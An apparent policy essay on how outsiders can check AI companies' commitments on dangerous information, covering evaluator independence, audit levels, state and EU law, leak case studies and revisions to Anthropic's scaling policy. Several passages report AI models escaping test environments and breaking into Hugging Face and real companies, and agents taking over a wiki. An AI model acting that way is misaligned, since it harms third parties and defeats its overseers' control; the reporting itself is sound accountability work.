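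Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at these companies. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside if it followed the independence rules for accountants, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but Gyges objects that a bank cannot send its supervisors away.

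The argument about authority is hard to answer, but METR's record is better than Gyges's verdict suggests. Since that essay appeared in September, METR has told the public that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked, that Anthropic's report was inadequate for ruling out misalignment, and that the company had dropped a check. A reviewer that can't compel a company can still embarrass it, as long as the reviewer is allowed to say publicly when the company has refused something. This right is probably worth more than access to a few more documents.

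Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the companies they assess. METR took no payment for the November assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it has signed a White House accord in which companies pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. If a company had several reviewers, it would matter less to the public if one of them lost the company's goodwill, but the company could also favour whichever reviewer complained least. Cotra thinks publishing the evidence would protect against this, because outside researchers could see which evaluators had done a good job.

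### How much assurance a rule needs

Reviews differ so much in depth that the fact that one took place proves little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company gives them, assume less and examine more of the organisation. The paper describes the levels for safety and security in general, so the last column of the table applies them to infohazard rules for the first time.

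| Level | What the auditors do | What this could show about an infohazard rule |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Match the best current practice, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Whether the cuts in a particular report fit the reasons given |
| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's word and assess the whole company | Whether staff follow the review procedure for papers, and whether managers misuse it |
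| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted | Whether the records of withheld findings are complete, with more confidence |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Whether the company has hidden decisions from the auditors |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

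AAL-1 would be enough to check a promise about redactions in a single report, because a reviewer can compare two documents. AAL-2 is a sensible minimum for a company-wide rule such as "two named officers will review every paper on training methods". Auditors would need to see the records, interview researchers in private and choose which decisions to examine. Even AAL-4 would not be enough to check a promise that no employee will ever reveal a capability insight, because a company can be honest and still not know about a leak. Companies should therefore promise procedures that someone can audit, and report known leaks separately.

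Auditors can do some of this without removing secret material from the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, at the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse information too sensitive to share directly. For instance, an auditor could ask a model to search a company's published papers for anything on the company's secret list and report only the number of matches. The auditor would not see the list, but someone would still have to check that the company had not tampered with the list or the model.

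They also want findings to expire when the conditions behind them no longer hold. If a company passed an audit in March and replaced its head of research in April, readers should not still rely on the March result in December. To keep auditors independent, they recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies cannot shop around for lenient terms, and waiting periods for people who move between audit firms and AI companies. Another body would accredit the auditors and could withdraw accreditation, so that auditors would not depend only on the companies' goodwill.

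### What the law adds

Unlike voluntary reviews, which companies can end, laws are binding on the companies they cover. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. In the European Union, companies can sign a code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Those duties have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission could impose fines for breaches from August 2026 under the Act's timetable.

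| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish it and follow it | Largely as in California | Companies publish a summary where that helps to assess or reduce severe risks |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and other legal duties | Largely as in California | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
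| Unredacted copies | The company keeps them for five years | Largely as in California | The EU's AI Office receives the full framework; the company keeps records for ten years |
| Notice of changes | Published with reasons within 30 days, if material | Largely as in California | Sent to the AI Office within five business days |
| False statements | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading the Commission |

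The most important difference is who reads the full text. California makes a company keep an unredacted copy, but no official routinely compares it with the public version, so the copy is mainly useful if a dispute arises later. The AI Office receives the whole framework at the start. It also receives reports on individual models, which companies may redact only where national security law requires it. Its staff could therefore check whether a company's public summary leaves out too much, although the Code does not require them to publish what they find.

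California's record-keeping rule would be stronger if companies also published a hash of each unredacted document on the day they released the public version. The attorney general could then confirm years later that the company had not altered the document. Anthropic already does something similar for software flaws.

None of these laws requires a company to have an infohazard rule. But California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't. If a company wrote into its framework that two officers would review every paper on training methods, skipping a review could break the law. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to put the rule in a different document. Anthropic, for example, says it addresses the requirements of laws like SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, so breaking its promise to disclose each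 redaction in a risk report would not necessarily violate the framework that California requires it to follow.

California's ban on false statements is broader. It covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how a developer manages them, wherever the developer makes them. A company that wrote "our public report omits nothing important" after cutting its worst test result could be breaking the law. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and vague wording is hard to prove false.

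California's penalty is also small. The law's strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for which $1 million is at most 0.2% of revenue. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, $1 million is 0.002% of revenue, while the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. By the earlier reasoning about when promises bind, California's fine alone would hardly deter a large company from hiding something valuable, even if it were certain to be caught. The publicity from a lawsuit might be a stronger deterrent.

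### A federal framework that nobody outside can read

The US government has a voluntary testing scheme for the most advanced AI models, but outsiders know very little about it. Axios reported on 4 August 2026 that the White House would not publish the scheme's updated framework, and *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported later that month that the administration was keeping it private.

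Relying on the Axios report, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote that outsiders would not learn which companies the framework covered or invited, what criteria the evaluators used, or which "trusted partners" could use a model early, and that the government would not publish its reasons for a result. The institute argued that people could then suspect favouritism when a model passed and political hostility when one failed. It accepted that the government should hide details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but saw no reason to hide the definition of a covered model.

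Under California's law, a company may cut passages from its framework, but it has to publish the rest and explain the cuts as far as it safely can. The White House has withheld its entire framework, so the public has no text to check its conduct or a company's against. If an AI company announces that it has passed the federal tests, its customers cannot find out whether the evaluators looked at how it handles dangerous information. The Cato Institute asks whether a company that made a false safety claim could still be liable for the resulting harm if the government had approved its model.

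## Holding a company to its word after a leak

Outsiders rarely see how a company handles dangerous information until some of it leaks. A leak happens when protected information reaches people who are not cleared to have it, because somebody passed it on deliberately, made a mistake or broke in. A company can keep its promise and still have a leak, so a leak does not prove that the promise was broken, although critics may treat it as proof. A company can also break its promise without any information leaking.

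### What a critic has to show

A leak counts as a broken commitment only if all of these are true:

- The commitment covered the information.
- The information came from this company.
- Someone broke a stated rule.
- The leak mattered.

Companies rarely publish lists of their secrets, so it is hard for outsiders to show even that a promise covered the leaked information. Suppose an employee mentions at a party that her company trains its models on texts in order of difficulty. If the company has promised only to protect "sensitive research", it can reply that it never considered this idea sensitive, and no outsider can prove otherwise. A published list like Conjecture's, which included new techniques for faster training among its presumed infohazards, would have settled the question.

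Two companies can also discover the same thing independently. Suppose a rival publishes the training method three months later, and an outsider had put the chance of a leak in that time at 10% and the chance of independent discovery at 30%. The odds of a leak are then 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%. If the rival's paper also uses an odd name that the first company invented, and such a match is 20 times as likely after a leak as after independent discovery, the odds become 20 to 3 and the probability rises to 87%. But only people who know the internal name would notice the match, and most of them work for the company.

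Whether a company broke its promise depends on the exact wording on the day of the leak. If a company promises "reasonable" security and a skilled intruder gets through, it may have kept its promise. The promise may also exclude the type of attacker responsible. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its security standard for more dangerous models had to withstand (Anthropic, 2026). Before that, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. A theft by a skilled employee acting alone could therefore have been a breach under the old wording but not the new. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, so a critic has to find the version in force at the time.

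Showing that a leak mattered is often the hardest part. The harm may take years to appear, and people who use a stolen secret seldom admit it. The company knows best how valuable the information was, but it has a reason to understate that value. Outsiders can at least ask whether the information was new to the people who received it and whether it is still useful.

### Meta's LLaMA weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model, and offered its weights to approved researchers "on a case-by-case basis". Within days, somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model.

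Outsiders could establish coverage and origin unusually easily, because the leaked file was the model itself and Meta did not deny that it was genuine. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left in an identifier meant for tracing leaks. Several days later, Meta did not seem to have acted on it.

It is less clear whether Meta broke a promise. The person who posted the weights presumably violated the terms of access, but Meta had promised to choose the recipients, not to guarantee that they would keep the weights private. In a June 2023 letter, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, what it had done to prevent wider distribution, and whether it had assessed the risk of a leak beforehand. Meta could have answered most of these questions before the release by publishing a commitment on dangerous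 information.

Meta defended its approach and asked websites to remove copies of the weights, but it could not recall copies already downloaded. The senators feared that criminals would use the model for fraud and malicious software, although they accepted that open models also help researchers. Meta evidently did not consider such weights too dangerous to share, because in July 2023 it released a successor, Llama 2, for the public to download.

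### The intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach in April 2023, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, from a New York Times report that Malaysia's The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

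Two people familiar with the incident told the newspaper that the executives kept quiet because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and because the executives believed he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The executives did not tell the FBI either.

The point about customers is a sensible one for privacy, but it has little bearing on a capability insight, which a thief can copy without touching any customer's records and then sell to anyone. Still, OpenAI probably did not break a public commitment, because it had no known public rule at the time on guarding such insights or announcing their loss. Its charter predicted only that the company would publish less.

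### Three lapses at Anthropic

On 26 March 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that close to 3,000 unpublished files were open to anyone who knew how to request them. They included drafts about a powerful new model, later released to selected companies as Mythos Preview. Anthropic closed the gap after Nolan's magazine, Fortune, alerted it that day. The company blamed human error in setting up the system that manages its website, where files were public unless somebody marked them private. METR's document system keeps files private by default, so forgetting to mark one does not expose it.

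Five days later, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. A post on X drew attention to the mistake. The code did not include model weights, but competitors could copy how it gets a model to use other software and work as an agent. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an early version of the tool had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025.

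Anthropic called the second leak a packaging mistake, "not a security breach". The difference matters to someone investigating a break-in, but a competitor learns the same thing either way. It would still be hard to call the leak a broken promise, because Anthropic's statement on capabilities research covers what the company chooses to publish, and this upload was accidental.

The most serious lapse involved access to Mythos Preview. The Next Web reports that Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and withheld it from general release because it was so good at hacking. About 40 companies could use it to strengthen their defences. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that a small group on the chat service Discord also gained access on the day of the announcement. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group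 guessed the model's location from knowledge of Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

About two weeks later the group still had access, although Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond one contractor's systems.

This leak comes closest to a broken commitment, because Anthropic had said publicly who could use the model and why others could not. But the group could use the model without being able to copy its weights, and Anthropic does not seem to have promised that its contractors would never let anyone else in. David Lindner, a security executive at another company, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. By Conjecture's formula, even if only 1,000 people had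 access and each was 99.9% reliable, there would be a 37% chance that none of them let an outsider in.

### METR's two incidents

On 31 August, METR (2026) published its own account of two security incidents. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material put an AI-written application on a personal server. A flaw silently switched off the login requirement. An attacker found the application and asked one of its AI agents for the key METR used to run public models.

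The attacker used the key for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000. METR failed to notice partly because its tests often use a lot of computing and produce spurious errors. A model developer had also given METR the credits for free, so no bill or spending limit alerted it to the problem. METR told the developer once it understood what had happened, and has since tightened its rules on using personal machines.

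In May, hackers who may have wanted access to advanced models began probing METR's systems. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a route into a database of unpublished test results. METR had intended the database to hold only results from public models, but it also held some sensitive data. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. METR found no sign that the hackers had discovered the flaw or read any private data.

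The March theft does not meet the test for a broken commitment on dangerous information, because the key gave access only to public models. In the May incident, METR broke its own rule to keep sensitive data separate, but as far as it knows the hackers took nothing. OpenAI, by contrast, lost technical secrets without breaking any known public rule.

The table compares the cases, including how long each incident stayed out of public view.

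| Case | Who made it public | Delay | Broken public commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA weights, 2023 | The leaker | None | Probably by the recipient; unclear for Meta |
| OpenAI's internal forum, 2023 | The New York Times | More than a year | No known commitment applied |
| Anthropic's unpublished files, 2026 | Fortune | Unknown | No known commitment applied |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Someone posting on X | Unknown | Doubtful, because it was an accident |
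| Access to Mythos Preview, 2026 | Bloomberg | About two weeks | Arguable |
| METR's stolen key, 2026 | METR | About five months | No, because the key opened only public models |
| METR's exposed database, 2026 | METR | Nearly four months | METR broke its own rule, but no known theft followed |

METR was slow to publish, but it explained the causes, its own mistakes and the repairs in more detail than any of the companies did. A few AI companies saw the account before publication, and METR made minor wording changes in response.

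### Why counting leaks misleads

Counting known leaks can mislead a reader who is comparing companies, because companies may report different shares of their leaks. If one firm has 10 leaks in a year and reports 80% of them, while another has 20 and reports 20%, the first will report eight leaks and the second only four, even though the second had twice as many.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
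| Actual leaks | 10 | 20 |
| Share reported | 80% | 20% |
| Leaks the public sees | 8 | 4 |

Firm B looks twice as careful even though it leaks twice as often. If it then cut its leaks from 20 to 10 and began reporting 60% of them, the public would see six leaks, and the firm would seem to have got worse.

A firm also can't report what it hasn't noticed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI system it was testing had escaped from its test environment and broken into Hugging Face. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records, where it found three occasions when its models had broken into real companies during tests. Neither Anthropic nor the victims had noticed the break-ins. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, of which six were affected.

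Google also learned in July of three break-ins by its models, but Willison (2026) notes that it disclosed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked. Google said that the break-ins had caused no harm and that its model had stopped each time it realised the target was a real company. In August, a reader counting published incidents would have found three for Anthropic and none for Google. These incidents were not leaks of dangerous information, but a count of published leaks would likewise miss any that a company had not disclosed.

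Outsiders could estimate how many leaks each firm has had if they knew what share of them it reports. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and seeing how many turn up in a later catch. Suppose Firm A reports eight leaks and Firm B reports four, and journalists independently learn of five leaks at each firm. If Firm A had already reported four of its five, its reporting rate is about 80%, which suggests 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 leaks in total. If Firm B had reported one of its five, its rate is about 20%, which suggests 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20 leaks.

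Such small numbers would give only a rough estimate. Journalists also have more reason to pursue a leak that a company has hidden than one it has announced. That bias would make firms look more secretive than they are and overstate their total number of leaks.

### Making it worthwhile to report

A company that discovers a leak can announce it or hope that nobody finds out. Suppose exposure would do the company 20 units of harm and the chance of exposure is 25%, so hiding the leak does 5 units of harm on average. If announcing it would do 8 units of harm, the company has a reason to stay quiet, but that changes if critics treat an honest report more gently and the harm falls to 4.

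Raters could score the leak and the response separately, and give credit to a company that reports a leak quickly, before anyone else reveals it. The credit should not cancel the whole penalty, because then a company could leak often and still score well by responding well each time. A commitment could set a deadline, such as 30 days after discovery, for announcing that a leak has occurred and what kind of information got out. The company would not have to repeat the leaked information.

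A legal duty to report would also bind companies that don't care about ratings. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report certain safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But it covers the theft of model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, and it doesn't cover the theft of a training method. OpenAI would not have had to report the 2023 intrusion under this law.

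When customers' data is stolen, the customers help make the theft public. Fireworks AI, which supplies AI systems to other businesses, suffered two breaches in October 2026. It notified affected customers and published details by 9 November, and one customer, Notion, issued its own notice (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). A stolen capability insight endangers people who have no contract with the company, so nobody is likely to be notified of the theft.

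Some leaks are dangerous to announce because people would then know what to look for. A company could report these in confidence to an outside body. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system in which developers report harms and near-misses to governments, independent experts and one another. Only developers that contribute would receive reports from the others. Developers would share details of how they build their models only with governments, so they could report the leak of a training method without revealing the method to competitors.

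The recipients would need good security, since a collection of reports about leaked secrets would attract thieves. Kolt and colleagues also want them to have technical skill, independence and the power to act on what they learn.

Confidential reporting already happens on a small scale. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes two incidents that companies shared anonymously during its review of four developers in early 2026. Anonymity probably made the companies more willing to share, and others can learn from what went wrong. But nobody can hold an unnamed company to its promise, so the outside body should know each company's name and be allowed to say publicly if one reports a leak late or conceals it.

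The companies have not agreed on what to report. In September 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan) revealed that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks about its agents taking over a German wiki. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI replied that the field had no clear standard for reporting unexpected behaviour by models and promised to propose one. Later that month, it disclosed six more incidents and said it would publish such reports regularly (Global News, *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, 2026). No large AI company is known to have made a similar promise about leaks of dangerous information.

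### When the person leaking is raising an alarm

Punishing leaks can also silence employees who see something dangerous. After the 2023 intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told its board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He told the New York Times that the company had accused him of leaking other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI denied that his warnings had led to his dismissal. Outsiders find such disputes hard to judge, because a company could punish a critic and say it was punishing a leak.

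OpenAI's old exit agreements restricted much more than the sharing of secrets. In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that departing staff had to promise not to disparage the company, even on the basis of public information. Whistleblower Network News quotes her as saying that a former employee could have broken the agreement by telling a friend that an OpenAI paper was poor. People who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned, although OpenAI said it had never taken any away for refusing. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes a clause requiring former staff to keep the terms secret "now and forever". Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee was quiet because of the agreement or because there was nothing to report.

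That July, anonymous employees complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's confidentiality agreements. According to Nicodemus, they said the agreements discouraged staff from reporting securities violations and required them to tell OpenAI when they contacted regulators. By then, OpenAI had dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it.

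Employees who wanted broader protection published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". According to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*, they asked AI companies to ban non-disparagement agreements about risk and to let staff report concerns anonymously to boards and regulators. They also wanted protection for people who went public after trying internal routes. TechRepublic notes that the letter made allowances for protecting trade secrets.

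OpenAI and Anthropic have since published policies on raising concerns, and the policies protect different things.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns covered | Misconduct and AI safety | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, through a telephone and online service open since April 2024 | Yes, through an outside company's reporting service |
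| Non-disparagement | Dropped from standard exit papers in 2024 | Promised in October 2024 that no such clause would stop staff from raising safety concerns |

OpenAI still forbids current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and cites national security as one reason. Staff can complain to the SEC or California's attorney general, but an employee who gave a secret training method to a newspaper would probably have no protection.

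Anthropic's policy covers fewer subjects. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that supports AI company insiders, notes that other misconduct falls under policies Anthropic had not published. The group adds that outside evaluators also seem able to use the reporting channel. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revision that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

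Suppose an Anthropic researcher sees managers approve a paper on cheaper training without the company's infohazard review. The company described that review outside its Responsible Scaling Policy, so she might not be able to report the skipped review through the channel for breaches of that policy. A company that makes an infohazard commitment should add it to the rules whose violation staff can report.

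Even a generous internal policy may give staff little legal protection. AIWI notes that such policies usually create no enforceable rights, because American technology companies generally keep the right to dismiss staff at will. It also cites research by Kohn and colleagues that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. This shows that having an internal channel is not enough to keep staff safe. It does not prove that reporting internally is riskier than going outside, since most people may tell their employer first.

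The Information reports that Senate Bill 53 and the EU's AI Act include protections for whistleblowers at AI companies. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with such protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. That concern is reasonable when an employee wants to publish a secret, but much weaker when she wants to show it to a regulator that can keep it confidential.

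A commitment could protect both secrets and whistleblowers by treating these audiences differently. It might read:

> Staff may give any information to the board, a regulator or our outside reviewer if they reasonably believe it shows a serious danger or a breach of this policy. They may tell the public that we broke a rule, but must leave out details that would help someone cause harm.

Under this clause, the researcher could show the regulator the full paper and tell a journalist that the company had skipped its review, but she could not post the training method online. Without such an exception, a rule like Conjecture's promise to dismiss intentional leakers could be used to fire an employee for revealing a broken commitment that the public needs to know about.

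Even a general warning can be dangerous. If an employee announces that the filter for weapons requests is broken, people will start testing it. The commitment could borrow from the rules on disclosing software flaws. The employee would report the problem in confidence, and could warn the public in general terms if nobody fixed it within, say, 30 days. The company could ask for longer, but the regulator or outside reviewer should decide, since managers may be the people she is complaining about. The same outside body should decide whether a disputed disclosure was a protected warning or a punishable leak before the company dismisses anyone over it.

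## Tracking changes to published commitments

An outsider judging whether a leak broke a company's commitment needs the wording that was in force on the day of the leak, and companies change their wording often. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. No infohazard commitment has a comparable public version history, so the RSP is the best available example of how an outsider can follow a policy over time.

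### How to follow a policy

An outsider starts with the earlier versions. Anthropic keeps dated copies of them on its website, and for some it also supplies a redline, which marks every deletion and insertion. By late May 2026 it offered redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, which were short revisions, but not for 2.0 or 3.0, which changed far more. A redline of a complete rewrite would be mostly crossed-out text anyway, so the reader has to look for each old promise in the new version.

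The policy also ends with a changelog, where Anthropic lists its changes and usually explains them. This is quicker to read than two full versions, but entries can lack detail or report changes late. For version 3.0, Anthropic wrote only that the update is a comprehensive rewrite and linked to a separate post. In the entry for version 2.1, it wrote that it had decided to drop a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current level. Critics say the promise was already missing from version 2.0, five months earlier, and the entry for 2.0 does not mention the removal. *Silent Revision* looks for gaps of this kind.

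The outsider can then sort each edit by its effect. An edit is stricter if it leaves the company less choice, looser if it leaves more, clearer if it states the same rule in plainer words, and a move if it transfers the rule to another document. The table sorts one edit from each of seven versions.

| Version | Edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Up to six months between full rounds of testing, instead of three | Looser |
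| 2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes | Stricter |
| 2.2, May 2025 | More kinds of insider fall outside a security standard | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Security against state-backed thieves becomes a recommendation to the industry | Looser |
| 3.1, April 2026 | A statement that Anthropic may pause development even when the policy does not require it | Clearer |
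| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Risk reports may leave out the last 30 days before publication | Looser |

In version 2.0, Anthropic doubled the three-month limit on the interval between tests, and in the same update disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late. It said the short interval had made teams test often at the expense of testing well. That may be true, but an outsider who only counted missed deadlines would probably have seen fewer of them afterwards, even if the company finished its tests no sooner.

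Some edits could be read as either clarifying a commitment or loosening it. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for models that automate AI research, to cover cases where AI speeds up progress while other causes slow it down. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, and AI doubles it back to that rate. The overall rate is unchanged, so under the July wording the model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic said the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which would make the edit a clarification. But crossing the threshold is one of the conditions for a compulsory outside review, so anyone who thought the old text covered such cases would say the edit loosened the commitment. A tracker should record both readings.

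### The May 2025 footnote

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, changed one footnote about the ASL-3 security standard. The standard is meant to stop most thieves, including criminal gangs and corporate spies, from stealing the weights of Anthropic's more dangerous models. Previously, the only insiders it explicitly excluded from the threats it covered were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new footnote excluded all insiders compromised by a state and all "sophisticated" insiders.

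Anthropic defined a "sophisticated insider" by access rather than skill, as anyone who has continuing access to systems that process model weights or who can request access for a limited time. The standard still covered employees with no such access.

Anthropic called this a minor revision and gave its reasons in the changelog. The standard was partly meant to address the danger of amateurs using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thought this would require many people to have an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than a theft, so the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. The standard also applied to models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, but Anthropic mainly worried that such a model would sabotage the company's work from the inside, which does not depend on theft.

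Eight days after the change, Anthropic announced that it was applying ASL-3 protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected the next day in a thread, *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (begun in 2024). He pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many employees could access systems that process weights, or exactly what such systems were. If most technical staff could, the change was large and would also weaken protection against outsiders, since criminal gangs often break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access.

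Greenblatt disagreed with Anthropic's reasons too. He argued that thieves would have more reason to steal models as they became more valuable, and that a stolen model could spread widely or help a less careful developer speed up its own research. He also suspected that the company's security had met the new standard but not the old one, which would explain the timing of the change. He acknowledged that Anthropic might have complied throughout, for instance by using temporary measures. He thought other companies had made weaker security commitments.

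Owen Cotton-Barratt replied in the same thread that a company may understand a risk better as the risk approaches, and may then reasonably decide that a lower standard is enough. Greenblatt answered that much of the value of a published policy comes from letting people comment before it applies, which a last-minute change prevents. Cotton-Barratt was fairly sympathetic and suggested that companies allow a public comment period, even a short one, before changing a policy.

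Anthropic could have answered much of the criticism by publishing roughly what share of employees the footnote excluded. That number would have been of very little use to a thief. Without it, readers could see exactly how the wording had changed but could not judge whether the change was minor.

The footnote also left room for later disputes. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the policy still promised protection against corporate espionage teams, including any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The disagreement is partly about whether staff at a company that supplies Anthropic with computing power count as insiders.

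### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that language and separated what Anthropic planned to do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry recommendations if other companies did not.

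The main commitment lost on dangerous information was Anthropic's promise of security that could stop state-level thieves from taking model weights. Version 2.2 required this security for any model that could dramatically speed up AI research. Version 3.0 recommends roughly the same level of security to the industry, but Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects and no longer promises to reach that level.

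Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if it paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME it made no sense to commit alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

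Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it at greater length in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He thought the old policy had worked when it set an ambitious but achievable goal. For example, it had pushed many departments to cooperate on making models harder to jailbreak. But Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and he saw no plausible way to be ready to stop state-backed thieves by then without pausing development, perhaps for years.

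According to Karnofsky, the old policy also made it harder to assess risk honestly. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, it would have to slow down or stop, which created enormous pressure to conclude that the model had not. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements, but he had felt the pressure himself.

Williams and Freund assessed the rewrite in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the text. Anthropic had not lowered any existing protections, and it now promised regular risk reports that also covered some models it used only internally. The old commitment had also always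 included an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, but the second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

Williams and Freund concluded that an honest policy was better than a commitment the company would not keep. They still worried that other companies would copy the retreat without also adopting the new reports. They also noticed smaller changes that readers could easily have missed amid the argument about pausing, such as the unexplained removal of radiological and nuclear risks from the policy.

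Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. One commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company so that it couldn't back out later, and that they had dismissed his warning that security against state-backed hackers was unachievable. Karnofsky agreed that people had easily got the impression of a binding commitment and that Anthropic was responsible for this, but he pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy.

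The two men agree on most of the facts, including that the text allowed revision and that employees made it sound firmer than it was. Comparing versions would miss those assurances, so a tracker should also record what executives and staff say about how binding a policy is. The rewrite was better timed than the footnote, because Anthropic explained it at length before the old rules would have required a pause.

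### Revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said the update brought a sharper focus and stronger requirements for reducing risk, but Fortune (2025) reported that it loosened the rules on releasing models. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk. It would now consider releasing a high-risk model after taking steps to reduce the danger, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI also moved a rule to another document, saying it would handle the risk of political manipulation through its terms of service.

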